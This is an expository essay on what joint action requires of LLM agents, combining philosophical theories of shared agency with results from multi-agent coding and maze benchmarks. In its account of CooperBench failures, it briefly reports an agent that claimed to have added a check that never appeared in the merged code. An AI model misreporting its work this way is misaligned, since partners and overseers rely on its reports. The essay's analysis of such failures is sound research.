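# Joint action among LLM agents: what reliable coordination requires and how to test for it

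## What joint action is and what theories require for it

Joint action is two or more agents acting together towards an outcome that depends on how their actions fit together. Examples include carrying a sofa downstairs with someone, playing in a string quartet and writing a paper with a co-author. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have been developing theories of joint action since the late 1980s, mostly with people in mind. The subject now also matters in practice, because people assign several AI agents to one job and expect their work to fit together.

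An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with a memory and tools for acting. The model reads its instructions and a record of everything so far, then writes text that may include a command, such as to open a file, run the tests or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the record, and the model writes again. That record is the agent's context, and it often includes private reasoning, which the model writes before it acts and other agents do not normally see.

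For joint action, the most important feature of the set-up is that each agent has its own context. Two agents running on the same model share their training and any instructions both received. But if one opens a file and finds a trap in it, the other won't know until it gets a message or runs into the trap itself.

Suppose two agents change the checkout program of a small online shop. The discount agent has to make discount codes work, and the currency agent has to let customers pay in euros as well as pounds. Both jobs run through one function, which adds up an order and returns the total as a number without a currency. Each agent works in its own copy of the program, and a version-control system merges the copies at the end. Each agent can finish, pass every test it wrote and report success. The merged checkout may still take five euros off an order when the discount code was for five pounds,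 although neither agent made an error that showed up in its own copy.

### Side by side, and together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of picnickers in a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, a dance troupe makes exactly the same movements in a piece for that park. The two scenes look the same to an observer, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle attributes the difference to their intentions, since each dancer runs as part of "we are running" while each picnicker simply runs.

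Taking account of other people is not enough for joint action either. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert: strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another, but they are not taking a walk together. The strangers are coordinating, which means fitting their actions to those of others, whatever the motive, as drivers do when they stop at red lights. Cooperation is acting to further a goal or benefit that one shares with others. It includes helping at no gain to oneself, as when a driver gets out to push somebody's stalled car.

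Cooperation can also be partial. *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (Fiebich, 2020) summarises an argument by the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, who lists four features that together make cooperation complete: a shared intention, absence of conflict, willingness to aid, and full effort. Ludwig concludes that only the shared intention is indispensable. Opponents in a game are in conflict but still cooperate in playing it, workers on a go-slow withhold effort but still work with management, and a singer can perform a duet without being willing to help if the other singer falters. Similarly, two software agents that each do their own part well but are not prepared to help each other will look like a good team until something goes wrong.

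Two agents could do the checkout job in any of these ways. If neither knows about the other, they are like the picnickers. If a lock stops them from editing the same file at the same time, they are like the pedestrians. They never collide, but the euro bug remains. Theorists disagree about what more joint action requires.

### Plans that mesh

Bratman begins with one person who plans ahead. Somebody who means to visit a sister in Boston next month buys a ticket now and leaves for later the question of how to get from the airport to her house. Plans of this kind are partial, and three rational pressures act on them. The planner has to fill in the means in time, keep all of his or her plans possible together, and not reopen a plan without new information. Bratman's claim is that these same pressures produce acting together once the intentions have the right content. For two people who share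 an intention to travel to Boston, the content is this:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. ("Together" is deliberately thin here; sitting on the same plane would count.)
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's own intention.
3. Each intends that it happen through sub-plans that mesh, and through each responding to the other in ways that keep the joint trip on course.
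4. Each one's intention persists, other things equal, if the other's does, and only then.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can know it from evidence.

The requirement that the trip come about by way of the other person's intention rules out taking them to Boston in the trunk of a car. The mesh requirement deals with a case from the philosophical literature in which two people both intend to paint the house, but one intends to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. *Joint Action and Development* (Butterfill, 2012) sets out an older version of the theory that was stricter about openness. It required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

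Helpfulness then follows from ordinary planning alone. If one traveller intends that *both* go, the other's boarding the plane is a means to what the first intends. So when the other cannot manage the luggage, a traveller who does nothing fails to take a necessary step in his or her own plan, which is irrational in the same way as never buying the ticket.

The philosopher David Velleman pointed out a difficulty with intending that *we* do something. People can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle, and what we do is not mine alone to settle. Bratman answers by requiring that each person's intention persist as long as the other's does. If my partner will carry on as long as I do, I can be confident enough that my intention leads to our doing it. Some philosophers feel that this treats the partner merely as something to forecast, and the dispute continues.

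On the checkout job, Bratman's conditions require both agents to aim for a merged program in which both features work. Each counts on the other's work as part of how that will happen, so the discount agent does not quietly rewrite the currency code to suit itself. Each also revises its own plan on learning that the function will return an amount plus a currency. The checkout could still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that Bratman's account of shared intention asks people to *intend* that their sub-plans mesh, and that two parties could sincerely intend this and fail completely.

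### What partners owe one another

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from a case in which José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José stops. Marta has a standing to demand that he go on, or to rebuke him, that a bystander lacks. If he says he is going home, she may well feel that he should have got her agreement first.

Gilbert adds a case that is hard to reconcile with Bratman's theory. José and Marta can be walking to the bank together although neither personally wants to get there. Marta plans to pick a quarrel halfway so that they both give up, and José plans to complain about his knee. They still have a collective goal, which gives each of them a reason to keep walking.

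Her explanation rests on a single idea, joint commitment, which works as follows:

1. The parties openly express to one another their readiness for the commitment, under common knowledge.
2. From then on they are committed to endorse a goal "as a body", which means that their separate words and deeds should add up to those of a single endorser of the goal.
3. No party can cancel the commitment alone, unless they had an understanding that allowed it.
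4. Each party owes the others conformity, and each has the standing to demand it.

People act together, for Gilbert, when each acts in the light of such a commitment in order to advance the goal.

Gilbert thinks the "owing" is not moral, since partners in a crime owe each other their parts in it even though they ought not to play them. Bratman doubts this. He describes two raiders, one of whom is slack about looting the village, and argues that the wickedness of the raid removes any entitlement to complain, though the two are plainly raiding together. In his 2022 lecture he imagines devotees of Ayn Rand who insist that they have no obligations to anyone but play very well in a string quartet. Others object that Gilbert's ban on leaving unilaterally is too strong, or that expressing readiness to one another already looks like a small joint action, which would make the account circular.

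The dispute over obligation is hard to settle for people and harder for software. But Gilbert's account draws attention to what happens when one party wants to leave an agreement. Suppose the discount agent writes that it will make all changes to the total function, and the currency agent replies "agreed". An hour later, the currency agent sees that it would be quicker to edit the function on its own. On Bratman's theory, going ahead would be inconsistent with still intending the joint result. On Gilbert's, it would also let the other agent down, and the currency agent has to ask first. Asking first protects the checkout whichever theory is right.

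### The duty to tell

Computer scientists began studying joint action because they wanted to build teams of programs. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B recognises the way home. If each intends to do his part only for as long as the other does, and both know this, the convoy can fail when A realises that he has no idea where B lives. A drops the goal because he cannot go on intending what he believes to be impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off.

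The arrangement is fragile even if this never happens. B could pull over with engine trouble, and A could infer that B now knows the way and drive on. B might foresee this and be afraid to pull over. Their good intentions do not help, because each driver knows the other could misread him.

Their repair takes a few steps. One agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until it believes that *p* is achieved, or can never be achieved, or that the reason *q* for wanting it has lapsed. The obvious version for a team replaces each belief with a mutual belief. That fails as soon as one member privately discovers that *p* is hopeless, since this member must now drop the goal while the others know nothing. So Levesque and colleagues define a weaker attitude. Agent *x* holds *p* as a weak goal, relative to *y*, in any of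 three situations:

- *x* does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- *x* believes that *p* is true, and wants this to become mutual belief between *x* and *y*;
- *x* believes that *p* will never be true, and wants that to become mutual belief.

With MB for mutual belief, MG for mutual goal and WMG for the mutual belief that each holds *p* as a weak goal, the joint persistent goal is

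$$\mathrm{JPG}(p,q) = \mathrm{MB}(\neg p)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{MG}(p)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{UNTIL}\big[\mathrm{MB}(p)\vee \mathrm{MB}(\Box\neg p)\vee \mathrm{MB}(\neg q)\big]\;\mathrm{WMG}(p)$$

Both agents believe the task is not done, and both want it done. Until both believe it is done, impossible or pointless, each can count on the other to be either working towards it or trying to report that it is over.

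A joint persistent goal therefore gives each member an individual commitment to *p*. A member who privately learns that *p* has been achieved or is impossible drops that commitment and becomes committed to making the fact mutually believed. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts name deliverables, since a contractor must be able to show the work as well as do it. They also explain why it is sensible to keep working despite some doubt about a partner, because the partner has undertaken to say so if the work is futile, and no team would finish anything if everyone quit at the first suspicion.

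The proofs need two simplifying assumptions: that an agent never changes its mind after judging a goal hopeless, and that agents can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief. Neither is safe for LLM agents. An agent can declare a bug unfixable and then fix it ten minutes later, or run out of budget before sending the message that would establish that belief.

For the checkout, *p* is the merged program with both features working, so an agent that finishes its own half has not yet fulfilled its commitment. If the discount agent passes its tests and then stops communicating, it breaks that commitment, as the driver does by pulling over to enjoy the view.

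In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe applied the theory to teams of simulated helicopter pilots in the 1990s. Before that, without the theory, the teams had failed in several ways. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving his company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the others planned a long detour around it. Tambe had been fixing such failures one at a time, with a special rule for each, but new ones kept appearing. He replaced the rules with a general model in which a team forms a joint goal only after one member requests it and every other member confirms, and a member that learns the goal is finished must tell the others.

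He also found that a joint goal is not enough, because members can pursue it in ways that cancel each other out. To address this, he drew on a related theory, SharedPlans. Lochbaum lists its requirements in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*. The group must mutually believe in one recipe for the task. For each step done by a single agent, some agent must intend to do it, believe that it can, and have a full plan for it, and the whole group must believe this. Every member must also intend that this agent succeed. A subgroup responsible for a step needs its own shared plan for it. Teams partway through a task normally meet only some of these requirements, and much of their talk serves to meet the rest.

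### Acting together with little mind-reading

These conditions are demanding, and small children seem to act jointly without meeting them. Tollefsen (2005), in *Let's pretend! Children and joint action*, argued that the standard accounts presuppose a robust theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. She held that young children lack this ability and still act jointly, so she revised Bratman's conditions to fit the social abilities they do have. Butterfill builds a further objection on the view, held by several psychologists, that children learn to understand minds partly by acting jointly. If this view is right, the joint action they learn from cannot already require intentions about other people's intentions.

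Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, questions the premise that children lack what Bratman asks for, reviewing experiments which suggest that one-year-olds already have most of it. In one, 14-month-olds worked out which of three objects an adult meant from the experiences they had shared with the adult around each one. In another, an adult stopped playing in the middle of a shared game, and every child, at 18 and at 24 months, tried at least once to bring him back in. Carpenter allows that the children in the second experiment may have wanted the adult only as a tool, because the games needed two players.

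Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010), in *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action*, ask instead what two agents need, at a minimum, to perform a joint action. They propose building blocks and do not try to define joint action. Someone lifting a two-handled picnic basket with a friend needs to represent the goal, getting the basket into the car, and her own task, raising one handle. She also needs to understand that her task alone will not achieve the goal. Vesper and colleagues write this as ME + X, where X may be another agent or just some other force. She does not need to represent her friend's task, or even to think of the friend as having intentions.

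They also add monitoring of how the action is going and prediction of what happens next, both over fractions of a second. They cite a study in which pianists kept better time with recordings of their own playing than with recordings of other pianists, presumably because one's own timing is the easiest to predict. Finally, they include the "coordination smoother", which is anything that reliably makes coordination simpler, such as exaggerating a movement or making it less variable so that a partner can read it.

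Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, require even less of the agents. They imagine a creature, Alphonso, who can track the goals of others' actions but nothing else about their minds. Alphonso finds one of his kin pushing a boulder on the path and joins in, and the two fall into a rhythm until the boulder gives way. The rhythm makes success more likely, so their actions have a joint goal, meaning an outcome towards which the actions are collectively directed. Neither creature needs to be aware that the goal is joint.

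A coding agent could work this way. It would keep in mind that the checkout must work and that its own change will not be enough, merge early and often, run the whole program each time, and fix any errors. It would not need a view about what the currency agent believes. Making small changes and keeping the function's inputs and outputs the same where possible would serve as smoothers. This approach catches the euro bug only if somebody has written a test that places a euro order with a pound discount.

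The minimalists acknowledge that their approach has limits. Vesper and colleagues say that accounts built on language, intention and commitment suit long-term planning and partners who do not know the details of each other's actions because time or distance separates them. Butterfill similarly accepts that colleagues who always meet for lunch at the same place and hour can coordinate by habit, but that people generally need to be able to think about each other's intentions when the aim is new, the circumstances are odd or the partner is unfamiliar. Two LLM agents that have never worked together, working in separate copies of a program neither has seen, are close to the extreme of unfamiliarity, where people would generally need this ability.

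### Two painters who do not care

Suppose Ann and Ben paint the same house and neither cares what the other does. Ann paints the street side yellow, and Ben paints the garden side blue. By evening, every wall is painted.

Bratman would deny that Ann and Ben share an intention. Neither intends the job to get done partly through the other's efforts, neither would change colour to suit the other, and if Ben went home at noon, Ann would carry on. For Gilbert, it depends on whether they openly agreed that morning to paint the house together. If they did, they are jointly committed, and their indifference doesn't change what they owe each other. Ann may rebuke Ben for using blue, at least if they agreed on a single colour. If they never agreed, they are just two people painting separately. Levesque and colleagues would find no mutual goal and hence no duty to report, so when Ben discovers that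 the garden wall is too rotten to hold paint, he can leave without telling Ann.

Minimal accounts disagree about whether Ann and Ben act jointly. Butterfill and Pacherie count any event that two agents' actions bring about through a common effect as a joint action of the thinnest kind, so Ann and Ben qualify. But they have no joint goal, because they don't coordinate their work to make a painted house more likely. Ann also doesn't fit the picnic-basket model if all she wants is her own yellow wall, since she can achieve that by doing her own task.

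Two coding agents that each complete their own assignment and stop are like Ann and Ben. But a house in two colours is still usable, whereas a checkout that defines the total in two different ways will charge people the wrong amount.

In each theory, participants act towards an outcome larger than their own part and adjust that part to help achieve the outcome. This is close to what Ann and Ben lack. The further elements (intentions about intentions, mutual belief about how things stand, an explicit division of steps, and rules about leaving) are worth adding when the work is long, the partners cannot watch each other, or the situation is new.

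### Five working conditions

For LLM agents on jobs of any length, the requirements sort into five working conditions.

| Working condition | Bratman | Gilbert | Levesque and colleagues | Vesper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Each intends that *we* do it | The commitment motivates, even against private wishes | Each holds the result as a goal | Each has a goal that its own task cannot reach |
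| Partner model | Intentions about the other's intentions | Knowing that the other is ready | Beliefs about the other's goals | Optional |
| Shared world model | Intentions largely out in the open | Common knowledge of readiness | Mutual belief about whether the goal is open, reached or hopeless | Monitoring of progress |
| Joint plan | Sub-plans that mesh | Actions that mesh as if from one endorser | Little; SharedPlans supply it | Immediate actions only |
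| Kept commitments | Each persists while the other does | No leaving without consent | No leaving without telling | None |

A motive is whatever makes an agent work for the joint result and help its partner, even after finishing its own part. It is a separate requirement because understanding others does not guarantee it. Carpenter notes that chimpanzees and other apes understand something of others' goals and intentions but apparently still do not engage in joint action in the strict sense.

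A partner model is an agent's representation of what another agent knows, wants and will do. The discount agent has one if it takes into account that the currency agent has not seen the discount rules. A shared world model is the agents' matching representations of the task, its state and who has done what. An agent can have an accurate partner model without a shared world model, for example when it knows that its partner is wrong about the state of the task.

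A joint plan is a plan for the whole group, with different agents responsible for parts that fit together. For example, it might specify which agent edits the total function and what the function will return. The last condition is that agents keep their commitments, which are undertakings to another agent that are meant to constrain one's later action. Gilbert and Bratman disagree about whether commitments create obligations in every joint action, but on either view, agents that work out of each other's sight have to be able to rely on them.

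These five are working conditions, not necessary ones. Bratman says the same of his own list, since other mechanisms may play the same role, and so can luck. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, describes people who each wrongly believe that the other's aims robustly support what they are doing together. The mismatch never comes to light, and the joint action succeeds, although it would have collapsed had everyone known. Something similar can happen in the checkout example. The discount agent assumes that the currency agent will leave the function alone. The currency agent intends to rewrite it but, for unrelated reasons, takes another approach, and the merge works. One good outcome is therefore poor evidence that any of the five conditions held.

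### What it means for an LLM agent to satisfy a condition

An LLM agent can satisfy a condition in a behavioural or a mental sense. In the behavioural sense, it satisfies the condition if, under test, it reliably does what an agent with the corresponding state of mind would do. For example, it tells its partner about a file that only it has opened, or sticks to an agreed division of work after a quicker way appears. Because an agent can do the right thing by luck, the tests have to cover many runs, different partners, changed wording and cases where helping puts the agent at a disadvantage. In the mental sense, the agent satisfies the condition only if it actually has the intention, belief or commitment.

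The objection to settling for behaviour is that people can behave the same way without the same intentions. In Searle's park example, people make the same movements in two cases, but only one is a joint action. The objection is stronger for language models, because a model trained on human writing will produce "I'll take the tests, you take the documentation" simply because people write that sort of thing. The sentence alone is no sign that anything will constrain what the model does next. Intentions in Bratman's sense do impose constraints, since someone who notices that two of their intentions conflict has to give one up. Butterfill argues that understanding intentions at all requires some sensitivity to norms like this one.

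On Butterfill and Pacherie's minimal account, Alphonso's boulder-pushing is joint because of the mechanism that coordinates the two creatures, and neither needs an intention about anyone's intention. As a proxy for common knowledge that a pig is near, the creatures rely on the pig being so loud that everyone in earshot must have noticed it. If this is joint action, even of a modest kind, the lack of human-like intentions does not by itself disqualify an LLM agent. Less minimal theories also support this conclusion. Bratman identifies shared intention by its functions, which are to coordinate action and planning and to provide a framework for bargaining. Philip Pettit, writing about groups of people, counts a thing as an intentional subject if its actions make sense in the light of goals and representations that it revises on the evidence.

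The reply is a good one, but it shows only that *some* joint action needs no intentions about intentions. Its examples are boulders and pigs, where the goal is in plain view. Proxies also fail in particular situations. When Alphonso and his kin find two equally loud pigs, their proxy stops working and they have no other way to choose. An LLM agent's "agreed" may be a similar proxy, reliable while the agreement is near the end of its context but useless after several hours of other text. The behavioural reading is therefore only as strong as the search for such situations, and a test that leaves them out will pass agents that should fail.

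The behavioural reading cannot capture the obligations in Gilbert's account. On her view, a joint commitment changes what the parties owe each other, and no number of test runs can establish that one program owes another anything, or that the discount agent has the standing to rebuke its partner. This hardly matters for getting a checkout to charge the right amount. It matters more when deciding who is answerable for a broken agreement, and the natural candidates are the people who deployed the agents.

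## How much two agents lose by working together

A simple way to see whether agents coordinate is to give the same job to one agent and to a team, and compare their scores. The solo baseline is the score of one agent that has all the information and does the whole task. The solo-team gap is that baseline minus the team's score. Suppose a company has 100 jobs like the checkout change, each requiring two features. If a single agent delivers both features on 60 jobs, and a pair with one feature each delivers both on 45, the gap is 15 percentage points.

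The drop in points from working alone to working as a team can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 60 jobs to 45 and a weaker one that falls from 30 to 15 have the same drop, but the stronger model has lost a quarter of its solo successes and the weaker one has lost half. It helps to also report the share of solo successes that a team keeps.

A pair of agents that scores lower than a solo agent on the same two features is losing something by dividing the work. The need to get both features right doesn't explain the gap, because the solo agent has to get both right too. If an agent gets any one feature right 70% of the time, and the features are independent, it gets both right 49% of the time, and so would two agents that never got in each other's way.

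### Two features, two agents, one merge

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on real code in *CooperBench*. They wrote pools of small features for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, and checked that a single program could pass the tests for every feature in a pool. An average feature changes 52 lines. Each of the 652 tasks draws two features from one pool. In 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions to the two features conflict, so the agents can't ignore each other.

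Each agent reads only its own feature's description and works in its own copy of the library for up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time, and the partner sees the message at its next step. When both have finished, a script merges the two copies and runs both features' tests on the result. The pair fails if the merge fails or if either feature fails its tests. The agents may divide the work differently, because only the merged program is tested. In the solo runs, one agent implements both features.

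Khatua and colleagues ran five models in self-play, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The percentages below are out of the 652 tasks.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved in pairs | Gap in points | Share of solo successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 20 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 21 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 22 | 39% |
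| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 8 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 2 | 73% |

The two strongest models solved about 25% of tasks in pairs, a little over half their solo rate. The abstract puts the average loss at 30%, but across all five models, pairs solved 558 tasks and solo agents solved 1,039, a loss of 46%. The weakest model lost little because it solved few tasks even alone. MiniMax-M2 did fairly well alone but lost more in pairs than any other model.

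Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, where adding people usually helps. But all their runs used language models, so they are comparing agents with human teams in general, not with two programmers working on these tasks under the same isolation.

On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to pass, as the two-agent design suggests. A 68.6% success rate for pairs implies about 83% per feature, and at that rate three features would all pass 57% of the time and four 47% of the time. The measured scores are well below both, so the extra agents probably got in each other's way. But pairs did far better on these 46 tasks than on the whole benchmark, so the tasks were not typical, and teams of many agents raise problems that a test this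 small cannot show.

### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but messaging did not raise their pass rate. When Khatua and colleagues took the message tool away, GPT-5's pairs still passed 27.9% of the tasks, and the average over the five models was 17.6%, compared with 17.1% with messages.

Messages between the agents raised the share of GPT-5's tasks that passed after an ordinary merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. But when a merge fails, the benchmark runs a script that tries keeping both agents' lines, and if that fails too, a small model trained to resolve such conflicts. The advantage disappeared after these repairs, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could resolve on its own.

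Software could not fix a disagreement about what the program should do. Khatua and colleagues call agreement on who edits which lines *spatial* coordination, and agreement on values and behaviour *semantic* coordination. Their example comes from Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, which has a filter that sorts items into groups. One agent had to add an option that decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, which they should by default. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options go into the line of code that lists the filter's inputs.

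The two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, and settled which of them would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and when. The agent responsible for the upper-case option mentioned the right default. Its partner later reported the opposite default in a status message, neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. The checkout's euro bug is the same sort of failure, and agreeing on every line number would not have been enough to prevent it.

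The instructions may explain some of this. Each agent was told to share its approach early "with specific line ranges", split files into sections that don't overlap, and avoid merge conflicts. It was not told to settle default values or the behaviour of the merged program. An agent that followed these instructions would have roughly the same conversation as the Jinja pair, so it is hard to say how much of the neglect is due to the models. Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt in response to failures and report only marginal gains, but their revisions also mostly concerned conflicts.

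Runs in which an agent's first turn included a plan also ended in a merge conflict less often (29.4%, against 51.5% when it did not). A plan that arrives before anyone has edited the file can still change what the partner does. The difference held in seven of eight difficulty bands, so easier tasks don't account for it. Runs without conflicts also named more line numbers (32.6 on average, against 22.5) and contained about two plans for every question, against 1.3 in runs with conflicts. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a sign of trouble. These are all correlations, since agents were not randomly assigned to open with a plan. They also concern merge conflicts, which the message experiment had already shown to be a poor guide to success.

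### What went wrong in fifty failures

To find causes, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them into three groups.

They attribute 42% to failures of expectation, where one agent has clearly explained what it is doing and the other acts as if it weren't happening. In one run, agent A announced that it would call a function that B was writing, and B announced where its code would go. A then proceeded as if B's code would not exist.

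Commitment failures accounted for 32%. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported it done, but the merged program had no such check. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report.

The remaining 26% were communication failures in a narrower sense. An agent asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" but got no answer, and both continued working from their own assumptions.

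Fifty cases are enough to show that all three causes recur, but too few to rank them. The percentages stand for 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and that of communication failures from 16% to 40%. The judgements about causes are also less secure than some others in the paper. Human experts agreed with an automatic labeller on 48 of 50 runs for visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, but Khatua and colleagues report no such check for the causes, which need more interpretation.

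It is also hard to infer causes from failures because GPT-5 working alone failed more than half of the tasks, so some failed pairs would have failed without any trouble between the agents. A broken promise in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Comparing how often agents break promises in successful and failed runs would help. Khatua and colleagues do describe habits that appear mostly in successful runs, though rarely even there: both agents confirming a division of roles, splitting a file at exact line numbers, or offering the partner a choice between fully specified plans.

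All three causes concern what passes between the agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) looks more broadly and identifies 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises the taxonomy's three groups as specification issues, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. CooperBench's causes belong mainly to misalignment. The other two groups include failures that occur because the people who set up the team left roles or requirements vague, or because no agent checked the result. The Jinja failure is partly misalignment and partly a failure of verification, since reading the partner's code would have exposed the wrong default. An agent in CooperBench can't open its partner's copy, but it can ask the partner to paste the line.

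### A maze with half the map missing

A CooperBench pair faces two handicaps. It has to coordinate, and each member knows less than the solo agent, which reads both descriptions. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated the two with a split-view task, meaning one that divides the information so that no agent can solve it alone. They drew mazes on a six-by-six grid, with a start, a goal and walls, and made two copies of each. In each copy they hid a random half of the cells, in such a way that the copies together showed the whole maze. They then ran 32 models in three settings:

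1. One agent sees the whole maze.
2. One agent sees both half-hidden copies.
3. Two agents running on the same model see one copy each and talk for up to 50 turns.

Any drop from the first setting to the second comes from having to piece the map together, and any further drop in the third comes from having a partner.

The score gives credit for getting part of the way. If the shortest route from start to goal has length *a*, and the agents' last valid position is still *b* steps from the goal, they score

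$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal in a maze with an eight-step route scores 0.75, and one that ends up further from it than it started gets a negative score.

About half of the models were nearly perfect when they could see the whole maze. Roughly a third did significantly worse with the two half-hidden copies. Virtually all of them did worse still as pairs. Small models made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, tended to drop the most. GPT-5-nano, for example, fell far below GPT-5.

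The transcripts show that a small difference in notation can make two agents misunderstand each other. Two Grok-3 agents described cells by pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same in either order, so the agents had no sign that they were describing different mazes. OpenAI's o3 model avoided this by opening with a message that fully explained its coordinate system, asked for the missing cells and proposed a next step. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols and little else.

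The opening message mattered enough that the result depended on which model spoke first. In cross-play, which pairs different models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In the second case, o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a weak model took over, and the weak pair improved substantially. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation between two weak models worked less well. Because o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote the first message, it could not have passed on a solution, only a way of talking about the maze.

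The experiment may overstate how much performance drops when agents work in pairs. The pairs had to agree on every move, one at a time, while a solo agent could write out a whole route and then review it. Davidson and colleagues checked whether the limits on turns and context explained the drop and found that unlikely.

A pair that does share a coordinate system still has to decide what to put in its messages. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, returned to the maze with that question. Agents usually propose a move, and a proposed move hides how sure the agent is. Their theoretical model shows what gets lost, and a version with three coins is enough to follow it. Alice sees the first and third coins, Bob sees the second, and they have to choose between two actions, 1 and 0. The chance that action 1 is right starts at 50% and changes as follows:

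- The first coin moves it by 20 points, up for heads and down for tails.
- The first two coins together move it by 15 points, up if they match and down if they don't.
- All three together move it by 10 points, up if the number of tails is even and down if it is odd.

Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. The chance that action 1 is right is then 50 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 45%, so action 0 is the better choice. If the two can only name an action, Alice says 1, because her first coin puts the chance at 70%. Bob infers her first coin from her answer, lowers the chance to 55% because his own coin doesn't match it, and also says 1. He would have said 1 whatever his coin showed, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and says 1 again. If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice says 70% and Bob says 55%. From the drop, she infers that his coin is tails and subtracts another 10 points, and the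 pair correctly chooses action 0. When they can only name actions, they choose the worse one in a quarter of all cases.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things an agent rates at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. Language models' stated probabilities are often not calibrated. In the maze, Shi and colleagues found that asking models to state probabilities was often no better than having them name moves, but correcting the probabilities for each model's bias before the partner used them helped consistently.

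### What newer models have changed

The best-known figure from CooperBench, that pairs of leading agents succeed about 25% of the time, or about half the solo rate, is out of date. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports runs with GPT-5.5 on the same 652 tasks. One agent alone solved 55.5% and a pair of equals solved 50.5%, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5. A team with a lead agent, a shared record of the tasks and a shared notepad solved 61.8%, more than the solo agent. The pairs' set-up also differs from the earlier one, so the model may not explain all of the improvement.

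The gap has not closed everywhere. Du and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent working alone solved 26, while an ordinary pair solved 13, the same halving as in 2025. A pair using their system, Relic, solved 28. Relic lets agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, and software then enforces those rules. Because the model was the same throughout, the difference between the two pairs came from how they worked together. The sample is small, but a drop from 26 to 13 is too large to attribute to chance alone.

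Du and colleagues also audited the benchmark and rejected 183 tasks, mostly because the hidden tests required something that the feature's description omitted or contradicted. For example, one description calls an input `compress`, but the tests call it `compression`. On the remaining 469 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 66.3% alone and 59.1% as a pair. Including the flawed tasks had made the gap look smaller, as one would expect, because they defeat solo agents and pairs alike.

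The audit's effect on Relic's own score is more suspect. GPT-5.5 working alone passed 51 of the rejected tasks and Relic passed 21, so removing them favours Relic. Relic scores 79.1% on the cleaned benchmark, ahead of the led team, but 63.0% on the 616 unfiltered tasks where it has a result, about level with that team.

Newer models also differ in ways that coding ability does not predict. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of three agents into ALEM, a survival game in which they explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some targets need two or three agents to act in the same step, and others need one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short window. The game scores this joint work separately from ordinary progress, each as a percentage of the maximum.

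On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 for ordinary progress, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13.8, but 4.2 for coordination, against Gemini's 17.5. Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller model, scored 9.5 for coordination, though it made half as much ordinary progress as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's agents traded more than any other model's but rarely turned the trading into joint work. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each had only ten runs per difficulty level, but Gemini's lead in coordination is clear even allowing for the margins of error that Tessera and colleagues report.

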